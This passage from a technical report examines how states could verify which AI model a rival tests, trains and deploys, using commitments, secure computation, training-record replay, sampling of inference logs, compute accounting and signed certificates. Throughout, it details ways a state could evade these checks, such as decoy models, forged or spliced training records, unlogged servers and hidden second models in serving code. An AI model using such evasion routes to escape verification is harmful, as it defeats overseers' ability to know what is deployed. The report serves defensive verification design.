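
A would need a different *r* or *d* to enter a weight of 9 instead, but the smaller commitment fixes *r* and B already has *d*. This method checks the commitment and produces the shares in a single operation, so A cannot switch models in between.

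### Two milliseconds for 32 megabytes

Wang and colleagues compared their check with that of FullPto, an earlier system for data markets, on a dataset of 32 megabytes:

| Check | Time | Computational security | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullPto with SHA-256 | 119 s | 128 bits | 0.01 |
| FullPto with LowMC | 3.49 s | 64 bits | 0.01 |
| SecDVA | 2.09 ms | 128 bits | 2⁻⁴⁰ |

The new check is about 57,000 times faster than FullPto with SHA-256 and 1,670 times faster than FullPto with LowMC. The LowMC version is also too weak for use between rival states. At its security level of 64 bits, A could find two datasets or models with the same digest in about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is within reach of a state with large data centres. A could then commit to one and enter the other.

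FullPto checks only a sample of the data, and checking all of it would take even longer. A sample is likely to expose a large substitution but unlikely to expose a small one. A check of 459 random blocks would miss every change about 1% of the time if A had changed one block in every 100, and more than 99.9% of the time if A had changed one in a million. Small changes can matter, since Agrawal and colleagues made a fair model unfair by altering a single weight. SecDVA checks every number in the input.

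The figure of 2.09 milliseconds evidently leaves out the time to send the list *d*. The list is as long as the data, and sending 32 megabytes over the 10-gigabit link that Wang and colleagues simulated would take about 26 milliseconds. They count *d* as part of distributing the shares, which the parties have to do anyway. For A's model, sending *d* would take at least 11 seconds. If the rest of the check grew in proportion to the data, it would take about one second more. Both times are negligible compared with a test that lasts hours.

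SecDVA as a whole also depends on a third party, although the conversion from commitment to shares uses only values that A and B hold. The trading platform hands out random material before the computation starts, and Wang and colleagues assume that it follows the rules and colludes with neither side. A and B would have to agree on a third party for this role or use a slower protocol that does not need one.

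Another drawback is that B keeps the list *d*, which is in effect an encrypted copy of the model. If someone later found a fast way to solve the learning parity with noise problem, B might be able to recover the weights. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long, too short to contain a whole model, so a state that wants to keep its weights secret for decades might prefer the slower hash.

The commitment also works with more than one partner. Sun and colleagues use it to ensure that a server uses the same private set of items each time it compares that set with those of its many clients. B and C could likewise use it to hold A to one model. Sun and colleagues report that their protocol is 28 times more efficient than a 2021 protocol in which the owner proved in zero knowledge that it had opened its commitment correctly.

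### Hashing the bytes that enter the test

A fast check is useless if it examines something other than the model under test. VIGOR-DFA, an October 2026 chip design described in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, shows two ways this can happen. Each party's computer contains a small protected module that can read the weights. The module can therefore hash them at ordinary speed, without a circuit of trillions of gates, but both states have to trust the modules.

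The designers list ten kinds of attack by a dishonest computer on its own module and on the other party. The modules prevent eight of them, including altered shares and reused random numbers, but they cannot stop a party from refusing to cooperate. The designers class input substitution separately, as "allowed by the functionality". To tie the test to a particular model, the parties have to add a commitment to the session's public settings, and someone other than the computer's operator must have authorized that commitment. A loading program in the module then hashes the weights before sharing them and aborts if the digest does not match the commitment.

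The module has to compute the digest itself, because a digest supplied by A's computer might belong to another file. Even that isn't enough if the module reads the file once to hash it and again to make the shares, because A could have the committed model in memory for the first reading and replace it with the decoy before the second. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack.

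VIGOR-DFA prevents the same attack on other data by freezing that data. The module copies the exact bytes into protected storage, or encrypts them so that it can detect any change, and then reads only the frozen copy. If a loader hashes and shares the weights from one frozen copy, A cannot swap them between the two steps.

Protocols without special hardware can have the same problem. To avoid hashing inside the computation, the parties might let A hash the model on its own computer and enter the digest as an extra input. That digest would match *c* no matter which model A entered.

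The second trap is the format of the weights. Developers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, a format with a movable decimal point, but most secure computation works with whole numbers, so the parties have to convert, or quantize, the weights. With 12 binary digits after the point, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 4,096 = 1,228.8. One program might round this to 1,229, while another cuts it off at 1,228. The choice barely affects the model's answers, but it completely changes the digest.

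If A had committed to its original file, the digest of the converted weights would not match, and even an honest A would fail the check. If the parties instead accepted whatever converted file A supplied, A could supply the decoy and say that it was the converted model. VIGOR-DFA requires a commitment to the exact bytes of the quantized weights. The alternative is to commit to the original file and do the conversion inside the computation, which adds work.

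A model's exact bytes identify it only if the parties have agreed how to read them. The same bytes produce different weights if the binary point is in a different place, and a different model if the layers are in a different order. VIGOR-DFA's public settings fix the number format and the circuit before the session begins. A public digest of the architecture alone would not distinguish A's 61% model from its 22% model, because both have the same architecture.

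VIGOR-DFA also requires each number to be written in only one way. Its arithmetic is modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, but it stores each number in 64 bits, so every number has at least eight possible encodings. The module accepts only the smallest. Otherwise, two files containing the same model could have different digests, and an honest owner might fail the check because its software had encoded a number differently.

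### A decoy with a valid commitment

VIGOR-DFA distinguishes computational correctness from model provenance. A computation is correct if it returns the right score for the weights that were entered. Provenance concerns where those weights came from and what their owner uses them for. A commitment alone does not establish provenance, because it only ties the weights in the test to weights that A chose earlier.

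Suppose A commits to the 22% model in June and enters it in July. The digest matches whichever of the methods B uses, and the score of 22% is correct. In the ideal execution, A sent this decoy as *w* in step 1, where nothing required *w* to equal *x*. B could not have detected the substitution in June either, because a commitment to the 61% model would have looked just as random.

Committing forced A to choose the decoy before it could learn anything more about B's questions, and A cannot enter a stronger model in C's test under the same commitment. But B knows only that the model A entered in July is the one it committed to in June.

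## Tying the commitment to an earlier declaration

A commitment binds A to the decoy as firmly as it would bind A to the real model. To learn anything about the real model, B needs the commitment to come with a declaration, such as "this is the model we finished training in March" or "this is the model our ministries use". A can lie in this declaration, so its value to B depends on how hard it would be for A to keep up the lie.

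Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest hashing a model's weights and the code that runs it after training, during the test and in everyday use. Matching digests would show that A trained, tested and deployed the same model. They rate the feasibility of this as "medium" and expect development to take one to four years. They regard the problem as solved in principle, but protected chips would do the hashing, and existing chips may not withstand tampering by a state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that the UK's AI Security Institute used such chips to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

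Even if the digests match, A can still choose which file to call its trained or deployed model. B therefore needs to tie the declaration to something A cannot easily fake. The options are the date of the commitment, the training run, real use of the model, and a random choice by B.

### Committing before anyone chooses the test

It is easiest to tie the commitment to a date. Suppose A sends B its commitment in June, and in July the two states draw the subject of the test at random from a list of 20 dangerous skills. A does not know in June which skill will be tested, so to be sure that a substituted copy of its model passes, it would have to train all 20 out of the copy.

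This makes the public exam a better check. If 1% of the exam depends on each skill and the skills do not overlap, a copy that has lost all 20 could drop 20 points, from 86% to 66%, and miss the 80% pass mark. An honest state's model would lose just as many points if the state had removed the same skills for safety, so B would have to treat a failed exam as a reason to ask more questions rather than as proof of cheating.

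*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer first commits to its training data and weights, and proves in zero knowledge that the weights came from training. Auditors decide what to compute only afterwards.

On its own, an early date does not stop A from committing to its older model, which is weak in all 20 subjects.

### Re-running parts of the training

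Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Each step runs the model on a batch of data and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the errors. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Anyone who has two neighbouring checkpoints, the data used between them and the training settings can repeat the training from the first checkpoint and see whether it produces the second.

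Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using this to police agreements on AI. The developer would keep a full record of each large training run, and the two sides would re-run parts of the training together. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, because the record contains the developer's most valuable secrets. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop.

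Training a second model from scratch would not work as a check. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, point out that two honest runs with different random starting weights end with different weights, both equally valid. Short stretches are repeatable, so their system checks those:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one, it saves the starting weights, the list of batches and the final weights.
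2. After each pass through the data, it hashes these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the top digest.
3. A random draw then picks the segments to check. The draw uses a number that did not exist when the developer published the digest, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.
4. The verifier repeats the chosen segments and measures how far its results are from the recorded weights.

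If a developer has fabricated a fraction *s* of the segments, checking *k* of them exposes the fabrication with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. When half the segments are fabricated, five checks raise that probability to about 97%. Nguyen and colleagues tested this only on very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

Their verifier measures a distance because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Comparing hashes of re-run weights, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, requires arithmetic that is identical to the last digit. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors could either remove the sources of variation, perhaps at significant cost, or model them statistically. In either case, the link to the test can be exact, because B only checks that the last checkpoint in the record is the file A committed to, without anyone recomputing it.

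*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applied the idea to language models with 100 million to two billion weights. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a hash of the data, and links each record to the previous one. It also replays a random 1% of updates while training continues. The software slowed the training of the two-billion-weight model by at most 19%, and it almost always detected inserted, removed or replaced training data when the amounts were large enough to matter.

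The design depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter it, copy its code or imitate its behaviour. That may be reasonable for researchers who want to show that they did not train on test questions, but a state that owns the machines and has months to study the program would be much harder to stop.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training would remove the need to trust either the program or a shared data centre. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can fold the proofs for each step into a single certificate for the whole run. However, the proofs are slow to generate. Liu and Sharma quote just under a second per update for a model with ten million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, A's model would take nearly 12 minutes per update, and 100,000 updates would take more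 than two years.

### False records and genuine weak models

A could try to forge the record. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have constructed false records that passed an earlier version of this check and took less computing than honest training. Baker and colleagues therefore ask that a record be faithful, meaning that re-running it gives the stated results, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced it without doing the training. Re-running samples tests only whether the record is faithful.

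To make forgery harder, B could require the starting weights and the order of the data to be chosen at random, so that A cannot arrange the data to steer training towards weights A has already chosen. B could also check whether each checkpoint has memorized the latest data unusually well, as models do during training. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which set of such conditions would be enough.

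One attack joins the records of two different training runs. Suppose the joined record has 10,000 segments and the only false one is the jump from one model to the other. Checking 300 random segments would find it 3% of the time. The weights move much further in the false segment than in the others, so measuring that distance for every segment works better and takes little compute.

A can also cheat through the code. Its "training" program could overwrite the weights with numbers concealed in the data, or the program that runs the model could contain a second, safer model that answers only questions about safety. B therefore has to check the code as well as the weights.

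A can also cheat without forging anything. If it trained the 22% model honestly two years ago and kept the records, every segment will pass.

The copy with one skill trained out is harder to declare, because its true training record includes the strong model. The checkpoint just before the last phase of training would score 61%, and B could ask to test that checkpoint too. To avoid this, A would have to splice records together or train a second model from scratch without the dangerous material. With the training anchor, A's best decoy therefore requires a full training run instead of a short round of extra training, though a rich state could still afford one.

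### Re-running records of real use

A gains little from a powerful model it never runs, so B can ask A to declare that the tested model is the one it uses, and then check samples of that use. Anchuri and colleagues mention fairwashing, a commercial version of the substitution problem in which a company gives its users a biased model and shows auditors an unbiased one.

A's data centres would store each request, the answer, and the seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random choices. Later, B would pick records at random, and a facility trusted by both sides would re-run them on the model A committed to.

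*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) explains why the seed matters. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "perhaps" 0.1. The computer lays these end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number and picks the token it lands on. A draw of 0.72 lands on "no". The seed fixes the draw, so re-running the same model with the same seed gives "no" again, while a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 would produce "yes".

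If the draw falls very close to a boundary, a rounding difference can change the token, so honest re-runs do not always match. Telling rounding from a different model therefore takes a fair amount of text. *DiFR* (2025), which develops the same method, finds that 5,000 to 10,000 tokens reliably reveal a wrongly configured model. At that size, the verdict applies to a whole batch of answers rather than to each one.

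Comparing the model's internal values as well makes the check far more sensitive, and can reveal small rounding changes from a single token. But Rinberg and colleagues warn that matching internal values show only that a text is consistent with a model. A could write an answer with its strong model, run the finished text through the weak one and record the weak model's internal values. The seed helps detect this, because the weak model would have picked different tokens using the same seed. A must not choose the seeds itself, or it could try several until the weak model's tokens matched a short answer.

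A could also get around the seed by pasting the strong model's answer into a new request and asking the declared model to repeat it. The record of that request would be genuine. The strong model would still have to run somewhere, and B could detect the substitution only by finding that run.

The check also assumes that A stores every record and does not edit it later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. A keeps the data and B receives only the hashes. If B later challenges a hash, A has to produce the data that match it. Optical splitters let A watch everything that goes to B, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in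 a few months.

### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of A's real use runs on an undeclared model, and re-running any such record reveals this. The chance that *n* random records include at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this comes to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 are as good for a billion requests as for a million. Smaller violations take more work:

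| Share of use on the undeclared model | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula and give an example: if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting at least one of them.

These figures depend on assumptions that A will try to break. The most important is that the records include the undeclared use. If A runs the 61% model on a machine that keeps no records, B's chance of finding it is zero, however many records B checks.

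A could also use the strong model very rarely. A weapons programme might need only 2,000 answers in a year when A's ministries make a billion requests. B's 300 records would then have a 0.06% chance of including at least one of those answers, and B would need about 1.5 million records for a 95% chance.

A single record may be too short to show which model produced it. If a re-run exposes only half of the false records, the chance of detection with 300 records falls from 95% to 78%, and if it exposes one in ten, to 26%. Honest records can also fail the check because of rounding. If one in 1,000 does, 26% of honest audits will contain at least one failure, so B would need a rule for following up failures, such as checking longer records from the same machine.

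B must also draw the records at random from all of A's use. Suppose the undeclared model runs on one server in 100, and B takes all 300 records from three servers. B then has a 3% chance of detecting it, because B has in effect drawn three samples.

### Letting the inspector choose the copy

So far, A has chosen which model enters the test, but B could choose instead. A might declare that 500 servers all run the same model. B would then pick one at random, and the weights on that server would go into the secure computation. If 50 of the servers were running the 61% model, one pick would find it 10% of the time, and 29 picks would find it about 95% of the time. To eliminate that risk, A would have to put the decoy on all 500 servers and do without the strong model on them.

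A needs very little warning to defeat this, because a server can load a 14-gigabyte model in well under a minute. Shavit deals with a similar problem by having the chips save copies of the weights in their memory at random moments. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The chip keeps a hash of each copy. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes, look for signs of tampering, and ask the owner for the declared training run that produced those weights.

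Shavit's formula for the number of chips is the sampling formula with one addition, the chance that a chip has saved anything useful. If a chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is

1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%.

Suppose a hidden training run occupies 1% of A's chips for a month. Each inspected chip has a 0.95% chance of holding evidence, so B has to inspect 242 chips for a 90% chance of finding evidence. Shavit estimated that catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations, anywhere among ten million chips worldwide, would take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors at 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

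Nuclear inspectors face a version of the decoy problem. They can check whether an object is a real warhead, without learning its design, by comparing its radiation with that of a reference warhead. If the host state supplies a fake reference, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors could instead choose the reference at random from missiles on active duty, because a state that put fakes there would weaken its own deterrent.

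Choosing a server at random follows the same reasoning, but A can cheat more easily than a nuclear state can. A warhead taken off a missile for inspection is no longer on the missile, while A can hand over one copy of its weights and go on using another. Nuclear accounting also relies on a missing kilogram of uranium leaving a gap in the books, and copying a model leaves none. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which lists material accounting among the IAEA's methods, cautions that such analogies have significant limits. It cites an argument that the largest models are somewhat easier to guard against copying because they fill terabytes, but A's model would fit on a memory stick.

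### When the model changes

Scher and Thiergart note that companies often change a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it. If A's declaration covers only the June model, it may be out of date by August.

Any change to the weights, including compression, requires a new commitment. The declaration should also cover changes to the program that runs the model, since that program could contain a second model. It should include the system prompt and tools if the agreement covers the deployed system and not just the weights. Moving the same files to new servers should not require a new declaration, though B may have to allow for different rounding when it re-runs records.

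A chain of commitments can record these changes. Let *c*ᵢ be the commitment to version *i*, and let *d*ᵢ be a short note giving the date, the kind of change and the digests of any new data or code. Each entry in the chain is

*E*ᵢ = h(*E*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ),

where h is a hash function. B keeps the latest entry. If A later alters the note or commitment for version 2, then *E*₂ changes, and so does every entry after it. A therefore can't rewrite the history without B noticing.

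*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that produces signed records of this general kind. The system trains a model for a developer and signs a list of hashes of the data, the finished model and other files. Anyone can later submit a file to check it against the list. So far, the system handles only fairly simple models for tables and images.

Scher and Thiergart think secure audit trails for AI models would take one to three years to develop. They would like these trails to be detailed enough to show whether one model is a copy of another with only a few changes. Zero-knowledge proofs may be practical for this sooner than for whole training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that developers can update a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the large base model unchanged. A would then have to prove only the training of the adapter.

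B still has to decide which updates need a new test. Retesting after every change would be safest, but each test of A's model takes hours. Retesting only after large changes saves time, but a small change can have a large effect, and small changes add up. If A may skip the test whenever an update alters less than 1% of the weights, 50 updates could alter nearly half of them. B can prevent this by measuring each change from the last tested version, not the previous one.

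A could also keep two chains and show one to B and the other to C. The two states can detect this by comparing their latest entries, but the comparison won't reveal a branch that A shows to nobody. A can copy the June model, secretly train the copy for another month and leave that training out of the chain, and all the entries will still be true.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if A really trained or used the model as stated. A set of declarations is complete if it includes every model and use that A should have declared. Baker and colleagues build their proposal around this difference. To check correctness, inspectors would confirm that declared training and use happened as described, and that the declared models have the required properties, such as a score below the limit. To check completeness, they would confirm that known data centres did no large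 undeclared work and that nobody is hiding a data centre.

The checks are only as good as the weakest of these four. If B catches every false declaration but finds a hidden data centre only half the time, A will use one and go undetected half the time.

For known data centres, inspectors can add up the computing that the declared work required and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Suppose A has 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If B can account for 95% of that, 44 million chip-hours remain. By Shavit's figures, a training run of about 10²⁵ operations takes around 2.8 million H100-hours at full speed, so the unexplained 5% would cover about 15 such runs.

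Getting much above 95% is difficult. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because software often repeats calculations to save memory. A dishonest owner could falsely claim such repetition and use the extra operations for something else. Electricity meters cannot show whether the claim is true because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the link between a chip's power use and its useful work is complicated.

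These methods suit very large models better than the one in the example. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Training a model with seven billion weights on two trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. A thousand H100s could do that in about a day at full speed. Once A has trained the model, a single chip can run it.

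Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. Other planners rely more on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that seven include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running declared work.

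Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews highly feasible within a year. Both can reveal a model that A never declared. The informer in A's laboratory, for example, gave B evidence that no protocol could provide. Intelligence agencies could also look for signs that A has a stronger model than it admits, such as unexpected economic gains or new military systems. Scher and Thiergart warn that two of the most important uses, cyber operations and developing further AI, may leave few such signs.

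## Inputs certified by someone other than their owner

In all the checks so far, A says which model is its real one, and B looks for signs that A is lying. B could instead require another party to certify the model. A certified input carries a signature from someone other than its owner, and the protocol gives no result unless the signature is valid. A commitment guarantees only that A has not changed its input since committing to it, so a certificate adds another party's statement about the model, for example that inspectors copied it from a working server on 3 June.

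Certification suits data that an institution produces. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that sequences a patient's genome and certifies the result. The patient can later enter the genome into a secure computation, and the other party can be sure that the patient has not edited it. The laboratory can vouch for the genome because it did the sequencing. But A trained its own model, so a certifier has no first-hand knowledge of the model unless the certifier re-ran part of the training or took the copy itself.

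### The ideal execution with a certifier

Call the certifier K. With K added, the ideal execution goes like this:

1. A shows K a model *w* and whatever evidence K asks for.
2. If K is satisfied, it tells the trusted party to record *w* as certified.
3. B sends its questions to the trusted party.
4. A sends the trusted party a model *w*′ or aborts.
5. If *w*′ is not on record, the trusted party tells B that A had no valid certificate, and stops. Otherwise it computes the score of *w*′, and B gets the score unless A aborts.

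A real protocol uses a signature instead of the record. K gives A a signature σ on *w*. With *pk* as K's public key, the parties compute

F(*x*₁, σ, *x*₂) = f(*x*₁, *x*₂) if Verify(*pk*, *x*₁, σ) = 1, and "no result" otherwise.

Requiring K's signature on the model is a validity predicate, like requiring a minimum accuracy, but a decoy is much less likely to satisfy it. A can train a weak model to reach the minimum accuracy, but training won't produce a signature that K never made.

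The proof that no protocol can detect the substitution unaided therefore fails for an unsigned decoy. If A gets a signature on the decoy, however, the proof applies again, because an honest state with the same weak model would hold the same kind of certificate. Let α be the probability that A obtains such a signature, whether by deceiving K, bribing its staff or stealing its key. If B accepts honest runs with probability at least *c*, then

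Pr[the decoy passes] ≥ α*c*.

If A can deceive K one time in five and *c* is 0.999, the decoy passes at least 19.98% of the time, however good the cryptography is.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their protocol meets the standard definition of malicious security. They prove in a separate theorem that a party that passes the checks has used its certified input, except with negligible probability. Both theorems assume that the certifier is honest.

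### Checking a signature on a model that B cannot see

Someone who checks a signature normally sees the signed data. B must not see the weights, so the parties could run the check inside the secure computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes more than 40 million gates for RSA, a common signature scheme, with a 1,024-bit key. The longer keys that rival states would want take several times as many. That is a lot for a short medical record, but trivial next to the 4.9 trillion gates needed to hash A's weights with SHA-256, which the parties would have to do before they could check an ordinary signature.

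Zhang and colleagues avoid putting the signature in the circuit at all. Their protocol uses scrambled copies of the calculation, which A prepares. Two random strings, called labels, stand for 0 and 1 at each input bit. In ordinary protocols of this kind, A hands B the labels for its own input, so it can choose any input it likes. The certified version works differently:

1. For each bit of A's model, the certifier draws two random strings, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1. It lists the string for the true bit first, without revealing what either string means, and signs the whole list.
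2. The certifier also gives A a secret key, from which A derives more random values for each scrambled copy.
3. A makes its labels by hashing the certifier's strings together with these values. It sends B the scrambled copies and the signed list.
4. B checks the signature in the ordinary way and opens some of the copies. Encrypted fingerprints in the list, which A unlocks for the opened copies, show B whether A made the labels correctly.
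5. For each remaining copy, A reveals only the values that go with its true bits. B then works out A's labels itself, using the first string in each pair.

A could try to cheat by swapping the labels for 0 and 1 at one bit, so that the label B computes has the opposite meaning. The swap changes the fingerprint that combines all the labels for 0 across the model, though not the bit's own fingerprint, which combines its two labels. If A alters the labels at other bits to compensate, the pairs at those bits no longer match their own fingerprints.

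The paper counts operations and reports no timings. The protocol adds one signature check and a number of hash operations proportional to *n*ρ, where *n* is the length of the input in bits and ρ is the number of copies. For A's input of 112 billion bits and 40 copies, *n*ρ is about 4.5 trillion. The signed list holds two strings for each bit of the input, so with 128-bit strings it would be 256 times as long as the model, or about 3.6 terabytes.

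The certifier's work also grows with the number of tests, because A needs fresh random values for each one. If A reused them, B could open a copy in one test, learn which label meant 0, and recognise that label when it ran the corresponding copy in another test. A therefore needs a certificate that covers a fixed number of tests.

### Proving a signature with the shares themselves

*Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh et al., 2024) adds certificates to protocols based on secret sharing. Its method requires an honest majority, so A and B would need at least one more participant, such as state C. The parties check the signature outside the main computation, which is much more efficient, but they must then ensure that the signed data matches the shared data. They do this by proving the signature valid with the same shares they use in the computation.

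The method builds on a classic proof. Suppose everyone knows a number *g* and the value *P* = *g*^*x*, and A wants to prove that it knows *x*. It picks a random *r* and sends *g*^*r*. The verifier replies with a random challenge *e*. A answers with *z* = *r* + *ex*, and the verifier checks that

*g*^*z* = *g*^*r* · *P*^*e*.

In the distributed version, each party that holds a share *x*ᵢ picks its own *r*ᵢ and answers with *z*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *ex*ᵢ. The verifier adds the answers and makes the same check.

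The weight 7 is again split into 64 and 44, with numbers wrapping around at 101. If the two holders pick 10 and 20 and the challenge is 5, their answers are 10 + 5 × 64, which wraps around to 27, and 20 + 5 × 44, which wraps around to 38. The answers add up to 65, which equals 30 + 5 × 7, so the check passes. If A had shared out a 9 instead, as 64 and 46, the answers would have been 27 and 48. These add up to 75, not the 65 required by a *P* made from 7, so the check would fail.

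The signatures need a little more algebra. In a scheme by David Pointcheval and Olivier Sanders, which is one of the two that Dutta and colleagues use, the certifier's private key is a list of exponents *s*, *y*₁, …, *y*ℓ. A signature on the numbers *m*₁ to *m*ℓ consists of a random σ₁ and

σ₂ = σ₁^(*s* + *m*₁*y*₁ + … + *m*ℓ*y*ℓ).

The owner disguises both parts of the signature with fresh random numbers before showing them. The share-holders can then jointly prove that the signature is valid by proving knowledge of some exponents.

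A dishonest share-holder could make a valid certificate fail by giving a wrong answer, as B might do to accuse A. Dutta and colleagues prevent this by making the shares redundant. When the parties combine such shares, a wrong one stays wrong in the same position, so the verifier can find and correct the errors as long as few enough parties lie. This would not work with only A and B, because there would be no honest majority.

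In the experiments, three parties took 33 seconds to compute on 5,000 numbers without certificates and 273 seconds when they checked the signatures inside the computation. The distributed proof added only 5.7 seconds and 14.4 kilobytes of messages. Seven parties took 386 and 3,645 seconds respectively, and the distributed proof added 8.2 seconds.

The advantage shrinks as the input grows. These are the times for three parties:

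| Numbers signed | Computation alone | Added by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.67 s | 0.52 s |
| 5,000 | 33 s | 5.7 s |
| 10,000 | 64 s | 18 s |
| 20,000 | 129 s | 65 s |
| 40,000 | 260 s | 246 s |

In an earlier version of the work, Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) calculated that the number of exponentiations each party performs, the slowest step, grows in proportion to the size of its input. The measured times grow faster, nearly quadrupling each time the input doubles from 10,000 numbers upward. Even if the time from the smallest run were scaled up only in proportion to input size, the proof for A's seven billion weights would take six weeks. The certifier's public key would also need an entry for every weight, making it larger than the model.

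K could use a shorter key by signing the model in blocks, but then there would be many signatures to check. Cryptographers speed this up with batch verification. Each signature amounts to a claim that some number βᵢ is zero modulo a large prime *q*. Adding up all the βᵢ and checking the total would not be safe, because errors of 5 and −5 would cancel out. Instead, the verifier multiplies each one by a random number δᵢ and checks that

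δ₁β₁ + δ₂β₂ + … + δₙβₙ = 0 (mod *q*).

If β₁ is not zero, then at most one value of δ₁ makes the total zero, whatever the other terms are. With 60-bit multipliers, a false signature passes verification with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁰. K would have to include the model's name and a position number in every block, or A could combine blocks from two certified models into a new one.

### Signing the commitment instead

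For a large model, having K sign a commitment to the weights takes much less computation. The commitment hides the weights, so B can read it and check K's signature outside the secure computation in a fraction of a millisecond. The parties then use one of the earlier methods to ensure A enters the committed model. SecDVA would need only seconds for this step, though it relies on a third party to supply random material. K can use any signature scheme, including the lattice-based standard that Dang and colleagues describe.

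B and C could see that A had used the same certified model in both their tests. The disguised signatures of Dutta and colleagues hide such reuse, which helps a patient who wants to stay anonymous, but in an arms agreement B and C want to know about it.

K has to recompute the commitment from the file it examined, using the random values A chose, because A could otherwise supply a commitment to the decoy.

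### Certifying the questions

B's questions could need a certificate too, since B can use them to extract unrelated answers from A's model. Recent work on certified inputs has focused on a similar problem in private set intersection, where two parties learn which items their lists share. A dishonest party can fill its list with guesses to learn what is on the other party's list. Koster, Falzon and Markatou (2025) say in *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI* that recent attacks of this kind succeed even against protocols proven secure against malicious parties. The usual remedy is a judge who approves each party's items beforehand. Bartusek, Garg and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol for authenticated lists that could support content moderation in encrypted messaging and watchlists for anonymous digital cash.

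A judge who approves a whole list learns the whole list. Koster and colleagues build on a 2025 protocol by Falzon and Markatou that avoids this. B could limit what a judge learns by committing to each of its 1,000 questions separately and opening a random 50. In the attack described earlier, B filled 511 places with copies of nine irrelevant questions, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly include some of them. The judge would miss a single irrelevant question 95% of the time, but that question could reveal very little.

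Separate bodies should judge the questions and certify the model. A single body doing both would hold part of the test and might also have access to the model.

### Who could sign for a rival's model

K might be a team from both states, a neutral body, a committee or a chip. What K has to see depends on what it certifies. K must run the model to certify that a file scores 86% on a public exam, but it only has to control the copying to certify that the file was on server 317 when inspectors chose that server at random.

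A joint team of inspectors could make a statement of the second kind without seeing the weights. The inspectors bring a sealed reader, a simple computer that both states have examined, and connect it to the chosen server. The reader takes in the file and A's random values, recomputes the commitment and displays a 32-byte digest of it. Both sides' inspectors sign the digest and leave the reader for A to destroy. Even if B had tampered with the reader, the digest could leak at most 256 of the model's 112 billion bits. A's remaining risk is a transmitter hidden in the reader, which A can look for.

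Neither side should be able to sign alone, and *Decentralized Certificate Authorities (2017)* describes a signing protocol that would suit this requirement. Each of two parties holds a share of the private key, and they use secure computation to sign with it, so the whole key never exists in one place. Each party independently computes the document's digest and enters it. The computation first checks that the two digests match, so neither party can trick the other into signing a different document. Both also contribute to the random number that the signature needs, so neither controls it. The parties have to decide by other means whether the document should be signed.

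Splitting the signing key between A and B is a weak defence against theft by A, which already holds half of the key and needs to steal only B's half to certify a decoy. B can limit the harm from such a theft by logging every certificate its inspectors sign and rejecting any that is not in the log. Either party can also block certification. A can delay the inspectors while it loads the decoy onto its servers, and B can refuse to certify an honest model to embarrass A.

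Using a neutral body removes the vetoes but requires more trust. A has to trust that the body, if it sees the weights, won't pass them to B, and B has to trust that A can't bribe the body's staff. The body also keeps its signing key in one place, so anyone who stole the key could certify decoys for every state in the agreement. After discovering the theft, the body would have to cancel all its certificates and inspect every model again.

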